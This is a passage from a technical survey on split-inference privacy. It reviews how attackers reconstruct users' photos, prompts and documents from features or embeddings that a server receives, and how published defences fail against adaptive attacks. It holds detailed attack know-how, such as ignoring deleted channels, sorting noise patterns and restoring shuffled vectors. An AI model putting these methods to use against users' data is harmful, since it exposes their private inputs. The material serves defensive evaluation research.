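Stopping even one layer short of the answer can still expose personal attributes, as it did in Song and Shmatikov's gender networks.

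## Tests of published defences against stronger attacks

Researchers have attacked several of these defences again with stronger methods, and usually recovered more of the photo.

### Removing information or misleading an attack

An encoder trained against a simulated attacker can hide information from that attacker while leaving it in the features, and other defences can also mislead an attack. An attacker who works out how the defence works can correct for it. Only removing the information before transmission protects the photo from better attackers, because they cannot recover what the phone never sent.

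Suppose the smile app's phone sets half of its 64 channels to zero. The white-box search treats each zero as a real measurement, so it looks for a face in which those filters match nothing and produces a poor image. The attacker can instead leave the zeroed channels out of the comparison and recover the face, unless the deletion removed edges that the other channels don't show.

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, attacked DISCO, a defence that deletes the channels that most help a simulated attacker. They took features from the last of the 12 layers of CLIP, a public image encoder, and used Stable Diffusion to keep the images in their search realistic. Another network, DINO, scored each reconstruction's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.93 for the undefended encoder and 0.32 under the strongest DISCO setting. The latter rose to 0.76 when the attacker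 ignored channels with small average values, which are mostly the deleted ones. About 70% of DISCO's apparent effect had therefore come from misleading the search. The rest may come from information DISCO actually removed, or a better attack may recover part of it. The test used only 30 images.

NoPeek, which penalises statistical dependence between photos and features, can mislead a search in another way. In *GAN You See Me?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same search on a network with and without NoPeek. The final mismatch between the candidate's features and the real ones was about 100 times smaller with NoPeek, because it makes the features of different photos nearly alike. A search that stops at a small mismatch could therefore stop at the wrong face. But unless the phone also adds noise, the attacker can magnify the small differences and continue, as with features that PATROL's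 penalty has shrunk.

Noise can mislead an attacker without removing much information from the features. Shredder draws its noise from a stored set of learned patterns, normally 20. Li, Yang and colleagues collected features protected with 50 such patterns and found that the features fell into 50 distinct groups. An attacker can therefore sort the features by pattern without seeing the patterns stored on the phone, then attack each group as if Shredder used only one pattern.

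### How far the trade-off curves moved

*Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests three defences, which are Laplacian noise, dropout and training against a simulated attacker. The paper's own attacker can submit images to the defended encoder but doesn't have its weights. It trains an undefended network on similar images, then trains a "distiller" to convert each image's defended features into the features that the undefended network gives for it. A decoder reconstructs the image from these cleaner features.

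The distiller helps the attack by giving it an intermediate target, but it can't restore anything the defence removed. It also adds layers, so part of its advantage may come from the larger network. On face photos, with ResNet-50 split after its second block, the distiller reduced the reconstruction error under adversarial training by 74% compared with a plain decoder. SSIM rose from 0.370 to 0.618, against 0.785 for undefended features. The error fell by 48% under noise and 41% under dropout.

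The CIFAR-10 results, from a cut after the first block of VGG-16, include accuracy at several strengths.

| Defence and strength | Accuracy | SSIM, plain decoder | SSIM, with distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, weight 1 | 83.1% | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Adversarial training, weight 2 | 79.8% | 0.457 | 0.678 |
| Adversarial training, weight 5 | 76.5% | 0.309 | 0.490 |
| Noise, scale 1 | 85.5% | 0.876 | 0.929 |
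| Noise, scale 5 | 83.7% | 0.796 | 0.885 |
| Noise, scale 10 | 82.3% | 0.723 | 0.839 |
| Dropout, 50% | 84.9% | 0.818 | 0.876 |
| Dropout, 70% | 83.7% | 0.732 | 0.821 |
| Dropout, 90% | 79.9% | 0.537 | 0.653 |

Raising the adversarial weight from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered SSIM to 0.457 under the plain decoder. Under the stronger attack, lowering SSIM to 0.490 required a weight of 5 and reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, twice the loss for similar protection. At almost 80% accuracy, adversarial training looked safer than dropout under the plain decoder but slightly less safe under the distiller. The gap under the distiller is only 0.025, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

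The distiller helped much less at deeper cuts. On faces, its error was 74% lower than the plain decoder's after the second block, but only 1.6% lower after the pooling layer near the end. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a deep cut.

The 2023 study tested a stronger attacker, which had the encoder's weights and StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. The attack, GLASS, searches StyleGAN's possible outputs for a face whose features match the observed ones. A variant called GLASS++ first trains a network to guess a good starting face from the features. The target network, a ResNet-18 split after its third block, predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity "attractive", with 79.97% accuracy when undefended. The table shows the strongest of three settings for each defence. The Siamese defence trains the encoder to give similar features to photos with the same label.

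| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | SSIM, plain decoder | SSIM, GLASS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.685 | 0.833 |
| NoPeek | 1.41 | 0.352 | 0.532 |
| DISCO | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| Adversarial training | 1.84 | 0.342 | 0.763 |
| Laplacian noise | 2.14 | 0.424 | 0.524 |
| Dropout | 2.62 | 0.490 | 0.766 |
| Shredder | 2.24 | 0.596 | 0.697 |
| Siamese | 2.41 | 0.553 | 0.797 |

GLASS++ does better than the decoder in every row, including the undefended one, so the fairest test of a defence is how much it lowers each attack's undefended score. Adversarial training halved the decoder's SSIM but lowered GLASS++'s by only 8%. Dropout and the Siamese defence also lost most of their effect against GLASS++. Noise remained effective, lowering the decoder's score by 0.26 and GLASS++'s by 0.31. This fits the idea that fresh random noise destroys information, while adversarial training may only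 hide it.

NoPeek is harder to judge. Its weakest setting did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered the decoder's SSIM by 0.31 but that of GLASS++ by only 0.16. Its strongest setting lowered both by nearly the same amount. Li, Yang and colleagues believe that NoPeek only makes the features harder to match, but their figures are also consistent with the stronger setting removing information from them. Each score averages only 40 photos, and the defences were tested on a yes-or-no task with 80% accuracy, so the results don't show how much they would reduce accuracy on a harder task.

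The third re-evaluation uses FIA-Flow, a generative attack that Ren and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at CVPR 2026. One network translates the features into Stable Diffusion's internal code, and a second corrects that code in a single step. The table shows results for an early stage of ResNet-50 on 1,000 photos of everyday objects and animals. The "Translation only" results leave out the correction step.

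| Measure | Undefended | Noise and NoPeek | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, translation only | 64.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Correct label, FIA-Flow | 71.3% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Same main object, translation only | 70.0% | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| Same main object, FIA-Flow | 70.1% | 55.0% | 44.8% |

Noise with NoPeek lowered the share of correct labels by 26 points against the translation network alone, but by 9 points against the full attack. DISCO lowered it by 27 and 12 points respectively. But by the main-object measure, DISCO kept most of its effect, with a fall of 25 points against the full attack and 31 against the translation network alone. The comparison gives one setting per defence and no accuracy for the defended networks, so it shows how much leakage the simpler attack missed, but not how far a trade-off curve moved.

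In a separate test, a classifier correctly labelled 27.7% of the images that FIA-Flow produced after training on only 128 pairs of images and features, compared with 36.8% after training on the usual 4,096 pairs. The features came from the network's last stage and were undefended, so the result doesn't show that 128 pairs are enough to break a defence.

### Recovered detail and invented detail

A generative attack fills in details that the features don't determine, so a realistic reconstruction may be partly invented even when its features match those of the original input.

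Measures of realism don't help detect this. Li, Yang and colleagues included NIQE, which scores how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original. At a deep cut, an older attack got the best NIQE score even though its output was nearly pure noise, and they dropped the measure from their tests of defences.

FIA-Flow's two vision-language metrics do use the original image. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini describes the original and the reconstruction separately. LVLM-C (consistency) is the share of cases in which the model classifies both descriptions as naming the same main object. LVLM-PL (privacy leakage) is the similarity in meaning between the two descriptions, measured with a standard text-comparison score.

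LVLM-C can show that a reconstruction reveals a dog, but not whose dog it is. LVLM-PL scores vary little. An older search that got no labels right under noise with NoPeek still scored 0.861, while FIA-Flow scored 0.929 on undefended features. DISCO's small reduction, from 0.929 to 0.916, is therefore about a fifth of that range.

The metrics can also rise as the reconstructed image becomes less like the original. On features from the last stage, increasing FIA-Flow's correcting steps from one to ten raised LVLM-C from 18.0% to 38.3%, while PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.2 dB and the share of correct labels stayed at about 37%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the rise in LVLM-C means more exposure, but it could equally mean that the generator produced a clearer object that was easier to describe.

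In the most informative check, Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms and attacked the same varied photos. After CLIP's third layer, the DINO score was 0.97 with either generator, so the detail must have come from the features. After the last layer, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 with the bedroom model. Much of what made the last-layer reconstructions convincing therefore depended on a suitable generator, although 0.72 was still higher than the score of every earlier search they tried. A bedroom model may also hinder the attack by making other kinds of images harder to produce, so the drop probably overstates how much detail Stable Diffusion had added.

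These results also weaken the advice to rely on a deep cut. However, this version of CLIP is a vision transformer, and Liu and colleagues could invert a vision transformer even at its last layer. This version may therefore be easier to invert at a deep cut than the networks that Yang and colleagues tested.

In the 2023 study, GLASS++ scored 0.833 on undefended features when its generator was trained on other people's photos from the same celebrity collection. It scored 0.727 when the generator was trained on a different collection of faces, not far above the plain decoder's 0.685. Most of its advantage over the decoder therefore came from the close match between the generator's training photos and the target's. The generator's training photos did not include the people under attack, so it could not simply have copied their faces from those photos. However, neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study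 measured whether a recognition system could match the reconstructed faces to the right people.

### The same problem in attacks on training data

Two recent papers examine defences against the recovery of training data. In this setting, the attacker searches for a face that a trained classifier confidently assigns to a chosen person, without having any user's features. The percentages the papers report do not measure how well a phone's features can be inverted, but the way the defences failed is relevant.

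In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) adapted an existing attack by changing only its search objective and step size. Against negative label smoothing, a defence that makes the classifier overconfident, the attack's success rate on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against Trap-MID, another defence, it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%. The rate against the undefended network also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%, so both defences still offered some protection, but far less than their designers had reported. The designers of negative label smoothing had tested a changed objective and larger steps separately, but not together.

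The identification rate also depended on which face recogniser was used. One recogniser identified 43.0% of the reconstructions from a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Another recogniser, trained in the same way as the network, identified 90.1% of the same images.

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) explains part of the failure. Negative label smoothing and two other defences, BiDO and MIDRE, make the classifier highly confident even about faces of people it wasn't trained to recognise. The attack's search starts from a random face, and the classifier soon becomes almost certain that it shows the target. The search then has little left to improve, so it stops at a face that is still far from the real person's. When the researchers softened the classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers, the attack's success rate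 rose from 29% to 84%, compared with 90% against an undefended network. The remaining gap suggests that misdirecting the search wasn't the only effect.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two photos and their labels. It lowered the attack success rate on FaceScrub from 85.9% to 10.9%, but they tested it only with standard attacks. Smith and colleagues found that adapting the attack raised its success against Mixup from 48.8% to 90.6% on the same data and type of network. Their blending was milder than Zhang's, so the stronger form might resist the adapted attack better, but until someone tests this, the 10.9% is weak evidence of privacy.

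### How strong an attacker to assume

Defenders can fairly argue that few real attackers have everything these tests give them. GLASS takes 20,000 steps per photo, which might be acceptable for spying on one person but would require a great deal of computation for millions of users. The 2022 attack needs thousands of queries to the defended encoder and photos similar to the users'. When the attacker had neither the weights nor the ability to query, an adapted GLASS reached an SSIM of only 0.392 on undefended features, even though the cut was shallower than the one where GLASS had scored above 0.8 with the weights. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* explicitly aims for practical effectiveness rather than provable guarantees against every adversary, and it assumes that the attacker can't see a small adapter network on the user's device.

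Protecting features only against a limited attacker is a legitimate aim, but the usual limits don't suit the server's operator very well. The operator often supplied the encoder and so has its weights, as Li, Yang and colleagues point out. FIA-Flow needs no weights and, after training, reconstructs each photo in one pass, which removes most of the computation. An operator can also store features and wait for a better attack. Assuming a limit is most justified when the system enforces it, for example with a secret that is different on every phone and that the operator never receives, and least justified when the limit is just the attack that researchers had available.

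### What an adaptive test includes

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the basic rule, for tests of whether a record was in the training data: the adversary moves last and knows the defence. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* applied it to five defences in that setting, and none effectively protected the most vulnerable records. For split inference, an adequate test would include these steps:

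1. Give the attacker the defence's design, code and settings, and withhold only what the operator could not obtain, such as a secret unique to each phone or the noise drawn for each photo.
2. Train a new attacker on the defended features at every strength. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses a fresh attacker for all the defences it compares. If the encoder trained against a simulated attacker, the new one should also have a larger and different design.
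3. Run a search, a plain decoder and a generative attack, and report the best result. Searches cope badly with random noise, and decoders did worse than some searches against dropout.
4. Change the attack to suit the defence. The attacker should ignore deleted channels, magnify features that the encoder has shrunk, and sort messages by noise pattern. Combinations matter, as negative label smoothing showed.
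5. Increase the attacker's data and training until the results stop improving. *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which defends split language models, repeats its own adaptive attack with a different text collection and twice as much training.
6. Switch off parts of the defence to find out which part protects the user. In that same work, reconstruction improved when the researchers removed the secret tokens, so the protection depends partly on keeping them secret.
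7. Check for invented detail by swapping the generator and by giving the attack another person's features. If the reconstruction scores almost as well with the wrong features, the score mostly reflects what faces have in common. For faces, a separate recogniser should also try to identify the person.
8. Put a simple defence through the same attacks at the same accuracy. According to the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), none of those five training-data defences could compete with a well-tuned version of differential privacy. For features, the natural comparison is a network that its developers retrained with random noise, which held up better against GLASS++ than several more elaborate defences.

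## Experiments on language models and stored text embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In split inference, the device looks up each token's embedding (a list of numbers that represents it) in a table, runs the model's first few blocks of layers and sends the server one list of features per token. The server runs the remaining blocks and predicts the next token, and this repeats until the reply is complete.

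### Why an attacker can recover text exactly

An attacker can often correct small errors in a reconstructed word embedding, unlike those in a reconstructed photo, because the original must be one of the entries in the embedding table. Suppose the closest entry to "cancer" is "tumour", at a distance of 1. Any reconstruction less than 0.5 from the embedding of "cancer" is closer to it than to any other entry, so choosing the nearest entry gives the correct word.

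In decoder-only language models, the usual design, the features at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. This also helps an attacker with the encoder's weights, who can try every vocabulary entry as the first token, keep the one whose features match, and repeat this for each later token. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most about a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ for trying whole prompts.

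Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack called SipIt in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour.

The attacker can also check whether a reconstruction is correct, which isn't always possible with generated photos. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a slower attack on the features of GPT-2's last layer. A correct token reproduced the observed features almost perfectly, while a wrong one made the mismatch jump. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction.

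Their attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search that considered more candidates at each position. It recovered content words almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes on common function words, so an imperfect reconstruction of "my father has lung cancer" is more likely to get "has" wrong than "cancer".

### The injectivity theorem

Exact recovery is possible only if no two prompts produce the same features. A function with this property is injective. Language models contain many steps that can discard information, so researchers often assumed that some prompts would collide. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this almost never happens. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last layer's output at the final token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. After $T$ steps of training, with probability one,

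$$s \ne s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \ne r(s';\theta_T).$$

The theorem covers decoder-only models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that:

- every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with kinks;
- the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

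The proof treats the distance between two prompts' outputs as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. A random point has zero probability of landing in such a set. For any two different prompts, the researchers construct weights that give different outputs, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. They then show that a training step can't compress a region with volume into a set with zero volume. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

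The theorem shows that the outputs differ, but not by how much, and in practice an attacker could not use a difference of a trillionth. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for near-collisions among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision and found none in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest outputs and added every possible next token to each. For the small model Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion pairs and no collisions.

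These results leave three practical questions open. One is how much noise an attacker can tolerate. The paper proves that SipIt still works if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' features, but it leaves inversion under stronger noise to future work.

Noise well above that limit may still fail to protect the prompt. Mistral 7B has 4,096 features per token, so random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each feature has a total length of about $64\sigma$. If two candidate tokens have features $10\sigma$ apart, the noise is about 13 times the theorem's limit of $5\sigma$. But an attacker who picks the closer candidate is misled only by the noise along the line between the two, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The attacker picks the wrong one less than once in a million attempts.

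It is also an open question whether quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, prevents inversion. SipIt still recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly from each of two models whose weights were stored in 4 bits. Rounding the features themselves before sending them is a different operation and could make two prompts' messages identical.

The third question is whether an attacker can efficiently recover a prompt from its final state alone. The theorem shows that this state identifies the prompt, but SipIt needs the features at every position to recover it. That requirement doesn't protect users of split inference, because the server receives the features of every token.

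### Noise in current models

*What Does the Server See?* tested split inference on ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion weights, with the first five blocks of each model on the device. Its attack, ActInv, searches for the embeddings of all the tokens at once, then replaces each with the nearest vocabulary entry. With no defence, at least 95.7% of the tokens it produced were correct on every model. The attack took about seven minutes per prompt on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, using one desktop graphics card.

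On Qwen3-0.6B, noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruined the replies. On Falcon3-1B, the same noise (a variance of 1) ruined the replies just as badly, with an average grade of 0.53 out of 4, but the inversion attack still had a precision of 78.7%. None of the noise levels tested on Falcon3-1B hid the prompt.

### PriPert

PriPert's choice of which feature values to delete starts from an optimisation problem. If $\delta$ is the change to the features and $\Delta$ is the resulting error in the attacker's reconstruction of the input embeddings, PriPert looks for

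$$\max_\delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \mu,$$

where $\mu$ limits the size of the change. When an encoder shrinks some aspect of the input to a tenth of its size, an attacker has to multiply the matching feature by ten to undo this, which also multiplies any error in it by ten. PriPert calculates which changes to the features would be magnified most in this way. In early trials, limiting the number of values changed worked better than limiting the total size of the change, so the final version sets a chosen share of the values to zero.

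On Qwen3-0.6B, PriPert hid prompts better than deletion by size did, and the model's replies were better. The table compares PriPert's results on that model and two others. It shows the correctness grade instead of the average, which fluent but wrong replies can raise.

| Share deleted by PriPert | Qwen3-0.6B: correctness | Qwen3-0.6B: precision | Falcon3-1B: correctness | Falcon3-1B: precision | Qwen3-30B: correctness | Qwen3-30B: precision |
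|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 | 88.6% | 1.99 | 94.5% | 3.85 | 92.7% |
| 30% | 2.42 | 59.9% | 1.46 | 82.9% | 3.46 | 74.0% |
| 50% | 2.33 | 37.3% | 1.00 | 58.5% | 2.82 | 47.8% |
| 70% | 1.82 | 18.0% | 1.08 | 32.6% | 2.56 | 26.3% |
| 90% | 1.84 | 3.5% | 0.46 | 7.1% | 2.29 | 19.5% |

The trade-off is good on Qwen3-0.6B, partly because its replies weren't very accurate to begin with. On Falcon3-1B, correctness had halved by the time 50% of the values were deleted, and the attack's precision was still 58.5%. For Qwen3-30B, the model people would most want to run on a server, the correctness grade fell by a third as deletion rose from 10% to 70%. The paper doesn't grade undefended replies, so the full loss is unknown. It also reports two different average grades, 2.92 and 2.36, for what appears to be the same setting on Qwen3-0.6B with half the values deleted.

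A bigger concern is that ActInv, the attack behind these figures, has the same designers as PriPert. The paper also tests three earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B with 50% deletion. The best of them scored 46% against PriPert (the average of precision and recall), compared with 96% against deletion by size. The leak may be larger than any of the four attacks shows. ActInv only partly adapts to the defence. The paper says it adapts because it compares features by cosine distance, which ignores zeros, but cosine distance also divides by the magnitude of the candidate's whole feature vector, including the deleted positions. The search therefore still favours inputs whose features are small there.

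An attacker could compare only the values that PriPert doesn't delete. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 features per token, so 90% deletion leaves about 102, which PriPert sends unchanged. If the attacker tries every vocabulary entry at each position, as SipIt does, these values should usually be enough to identify the token among about 150,000. The paper tests SipIt on undefended and noisy features but not against PriPert. DISCO lost most of its apparent effect on CLIP once attackers ignored the deleted channels, and PriPert could fail in the same way.

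PriPert's theoretical guarantee is a minimum reconstruction error that supposedly applies to any attacker, but the derivation assumes that the attacker inverts the altered features as they arrive, without correcting for the deletions.

### Protecting the reply as well

If the server runs the model's last block, it can read the reply, however well the device hides the prompt. The device therefore has to run the end of the model too.

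*Split-and-Denoise* (2023) keeps only the language model's embedding table on the device. The device adds noise to the embeddings to satisfy local differential privacy, the server runs its unmodified model on them, and the device denoises the output with a small network. That network can use the original text and the added noise, neither of which the server has.

Local differential privacy's guarantee holds whichever attack the server runs. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 bits for each token, a token's features alone can raise the attacker's chance of guessing it from one in 50,000 to at most about one in 49. The neighbouring words also help the attacker. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection but adds more noise for the denoiser to correct.

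In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) instead retrain the model to protect both the prompt and the reply. The device runs the first four and last four layers, and the server runs the 20 or 24 in between. Each new token of the reply goes back through the first layers, so the server can try to recover the reply both from the features it receives and from those it sends back.

The PIDI attack guesses the reply by passing the server's output through the last layers of the original public model, and guesses the prompt with a network trained on 50 examples. It then refines both guesses so that their features match those the server received, working through the text in sections of 50 tokens. For every combination of three models and three datasets, it scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to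 1.

Their defence, ADMI, combines three changes:

- A noisy bottleneck after the first layers limits how much information about the prompt reaches the server. Training penalises an upper bound on that information.
- Another penalty pushes the last layers away from the public version, so the attacker can't use the public layers to read the reply.
- An adapter on the device passes information from the first layers straight to the last ones. This makes up for some of what the bottleneck removed, without showing it to the server.

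The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on questions about company filings. METEOR measures how closely the replies match reference answers. DP-Forward adds noise designed for differential privacy, MID uses a bottleneck without the other two changes, and DualGuard is the earlier two-ended defence that ADMI builds on.

| Defence | Reply quality (METEOR) | Prompt recovered (BLEU) | Reply recovered (BLEU) |
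|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| DP-Forward | 0.549 | 0.662 | 0.780 |
| Deleting feature values | 0.554 | 0.471 | 0.763 |
| MID | 0.510 | 0.026 | 0.308 |
| DualGuard | 0.459 | 0.000 | 0.592 |
| ADMI | 0.516 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

ADMI lowered reply quality by 8% here and nearly eliminated what PIDI recovered. MID protected the prompt just as well, so ADMI's main advantage is protecting the reply. Across all nine combinations, average METEOR fell from 0.307 to 0.293, but individual changes ranged from a 30% drop to a 16% rise, so the average may depend heavily on which tasks were included.

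Gu and colleagues didn't test Split-and-Denoise. The method in the table most similar to it, DP-Forward, preserved quality at the noise level used but left most of the text recoverable. Stronger noise with a denoiser on the device might do better. The two approaches also suit different users, because Split-and-Denoise works with a provider's existing model, while ADMI requires the provider's help with retraining. ADMI also slowed replies, cutting tokens per second by 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% on Llama 3 8B.

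PIDI wasn't always the strongest attack on ADMI. On Qwen2.5-7B with general instructions, it recovered the defended replies with a BLEU of 0.489, while running the server's output through the public model's last layers gave 0.757. This simpler attack scored only slightly higher, 0.807, without a defence, so the training had evidently not moved the last layers far enough from the public ones in this case.

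The low scores on prompts also depend on what the attacker knows. PIDI matches features using the original public layers, but the defended device runs retrained layers that the server is assumed not to have. A server that obtained the retrained layers, or many pairs of prompts and defended features, could mount a stronger attack. The noisy bottleneck should still limit this attack somewhat, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

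### Running more blocks on the device

Three studies varied how many blocks the device runs before it sends the features. The Qwen3 test deleted the smallest half of the feature values at every depth. In the Llama test, the device also ran as many blocks at the end of the model as at the start. The Mistral figures come from *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, whose attacker didn't have the device's weights and trained a small decoder on about 880 examples.

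| First blocks on the device | Qwen3-0.6B: precision | Llama 3.2 3B, undefended: BLEU for prompt | Mistral 7B, undefended: tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | – | 58.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.954 | – |
| 4 | 95.8% | 0.844 | 44.3% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 0.726 | – |
| 6 | 86.1% | 0.623 | 44.8% |
| 7 | 77.7% | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 34.8% |

All three attacks did worse at deeper cuts, probably because deeper features are harder for them to search or decode. But the injectivity theorem implies that undefended features at any depth still identify the prompt. SipIt took only slightly longer on GPT-2's last layers than on its first, and Słowikowski and Majewski worked from the last layer throughout.

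The Mistral decoder was especially limited. It processed each token without the surrounding words, and its results varied by about 10 points between runs. It also represents a server that lacks the device's layers. For a public model, that is realistic only if the user has privately retrained those layers. A deeper cut alone offers little protection against a server that has the weights, but it may still help when combined with noise, as it did for images.

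### Embeddings stored for search

Many search systems convert each passage of text into a single embedding and store it in a database, often run by another company. To answer a query, the system embeds it too and returns the passages with the most similar embeddings. Chatbots use the same method to look up documents. The stored vectors are features of the text, so the database's operator, much like the server in split inference, holds features it could try to invert. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), people commonly assume that embeddings keep the meaning and discard the wording, which would make the text impossible to reconstruct.

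Morris and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They trained a model to guess the text and then correct the guess several times by comparing its embedding with the stored one. The attack recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, so a single vector was often enough to recover a short text, even without features for every token.

They also tried adding noise. As *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) writes it, the defence stores

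$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x) = \phi(x) + \lambda\,\epsilon,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 1 in each entry, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 0.01$, search quality across 15 tasks fell by only 2%, but the reconstruction's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. More noise than that severely damaged both.

Search still works with this much noise because it only compares scores. If the query's embedding has a length of 1, noise with $\lambda = 0.01$ changes each passage's score by about 0.01, which is usually too little to reorder the best matches. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores change by about 0.1, and unrelated passages can rank above relevant ones. Recovering the exact wording depends on much finer differences between embeddings, so the 2023 attack failed at a lower noise level than search did.

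Later attacks worked better on noisy embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that its attack succeeds whenever the noise is weak enough for search to work. Noise with $\lambda = 0.1$ roughly halved the attack's score for recovered words but reduced search quality to about zero. However, this attack can match an embedding's meaning without recovering the wording. In the tests of *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), the same attack found text with embeddings very similar to the targets (a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.96), but its BLEU score was only about 0.01.

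*Denoising-Aware Inversion* adapts the attack to the noise and recovers wording. It raised BLEU to 0.49, compared with 0.19 for an attacker who had only trained on noisy embeddings. On the two embedding models tested, the adapted attack reached 78% and 72% of the score without noise. Much of the protection that noise seemed to give in 2023 may therefore have been due to an attack that wasn't built to handle it. Morris and colleagues also warn that an attacker might still infer a patient's treatment or area of medicine even when the BLEU score is low.

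*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) likewise says that search remains effective only with minimal noise. It also describes a defence that multiplies the embeddings by a secret number. If the original embeddings all have length 1, as is common, an attacker can undo this by dividing each stored vector by its length.

### Documents stored as a grid of vectors

Some newer search systems work directly on images of document pages. They divide each page into patches and store one vector per patch, from left to right and top to bottom. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, tested whether someone with only these vectors could redraw the page. They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and attacked 2,000 others. The search system they used stores an average of 1,241 vectors per page.

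They measured how many of the original words a text-recognition program could read in the redrawn page. They also used each redrawn page to search all 19,252 pages in the collection and checked whether its original came first. Pages of the same kind share many words, so as a baseline they replaced each redrawn page with the training page whose vectors were most similar.

The researchers tested two changes to how the vectors are stored, both of which take little compute. Pooling merges groups of similar vectors, which also saves space. Shuffling stores the vectors in random order. The table gives search quality as a share of the original score on NDCG@10, which rates the top ten results.

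| What the database stores | Search quality kept | Words recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors in order | 100% | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| Pooled, a third as many vectors | 99.2% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Pooled, a ninth as many vectors | 97.8% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 100% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, order restored by the attacker | 100% | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| Baseline: most similar training page | – | 23.4% | 19.9% |

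Shuffling a page's stored vectors doesn't affect search, because the system finds the best match for each query vector anywhere on the page and adds up the scores.

But the encoder processes each patch together with the rest of the page, so each vector still contains some information about its patch's position. A second network trained to predict these positions was wrong by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random order. After the attacker used these predictions to restore the order, 93.5% of the redrawn pages could be matched to their originals.

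The attack recovered 23.1% of words after restoring the order, but this is weaker evidence because the baseline scored 23.4% without recovering anything from the page itself. Numbers, capitalised words and acronyms are more informative, since unrelated pages share fewer of them. The attack recovered 21.2% of these, compared with 14.6% for the baseline, so it probably recovered some of the page's own details, though far fewer than from the unshuffled vectors, where it recovered 45.0%.

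Pooling looks like a very good trade-off, since it lowers search quality by between 1% and 2% and saves storage. Unlike shuffling, merging vectors removes information. But Liu and colleagues didn't try to work out where the pooled vectors belonged on the page, which is the step that defeated shuffling. They describe inversion of pooled vectors as an open problem.

The leak also varies between systems. On a second search system, the same attack recovered only 7.9% of the words from unprotected vectors, well below that system's baseline of 22.3%, though 70.2% of the redrawn pages could still be traced to their originals. Restoring a shuffled order also worked much less well, with 11.2% of originals ranked first. The smaller training set was ruled out as the cause, because the attack on the first system did slightly better when trained on the same smaller collections. The researchers could not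 tell which property of the second encoder made it leak less.

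## Deployed alternatives: encrypted computation, secure hardware and several servers

The defences described so far change what the features contain, and most of them reduce accuracy. Other methods leave the network's calculation almost unchanged but hide it from the operator. They require more computing time, more network traffic or trust in someone besides the operator.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

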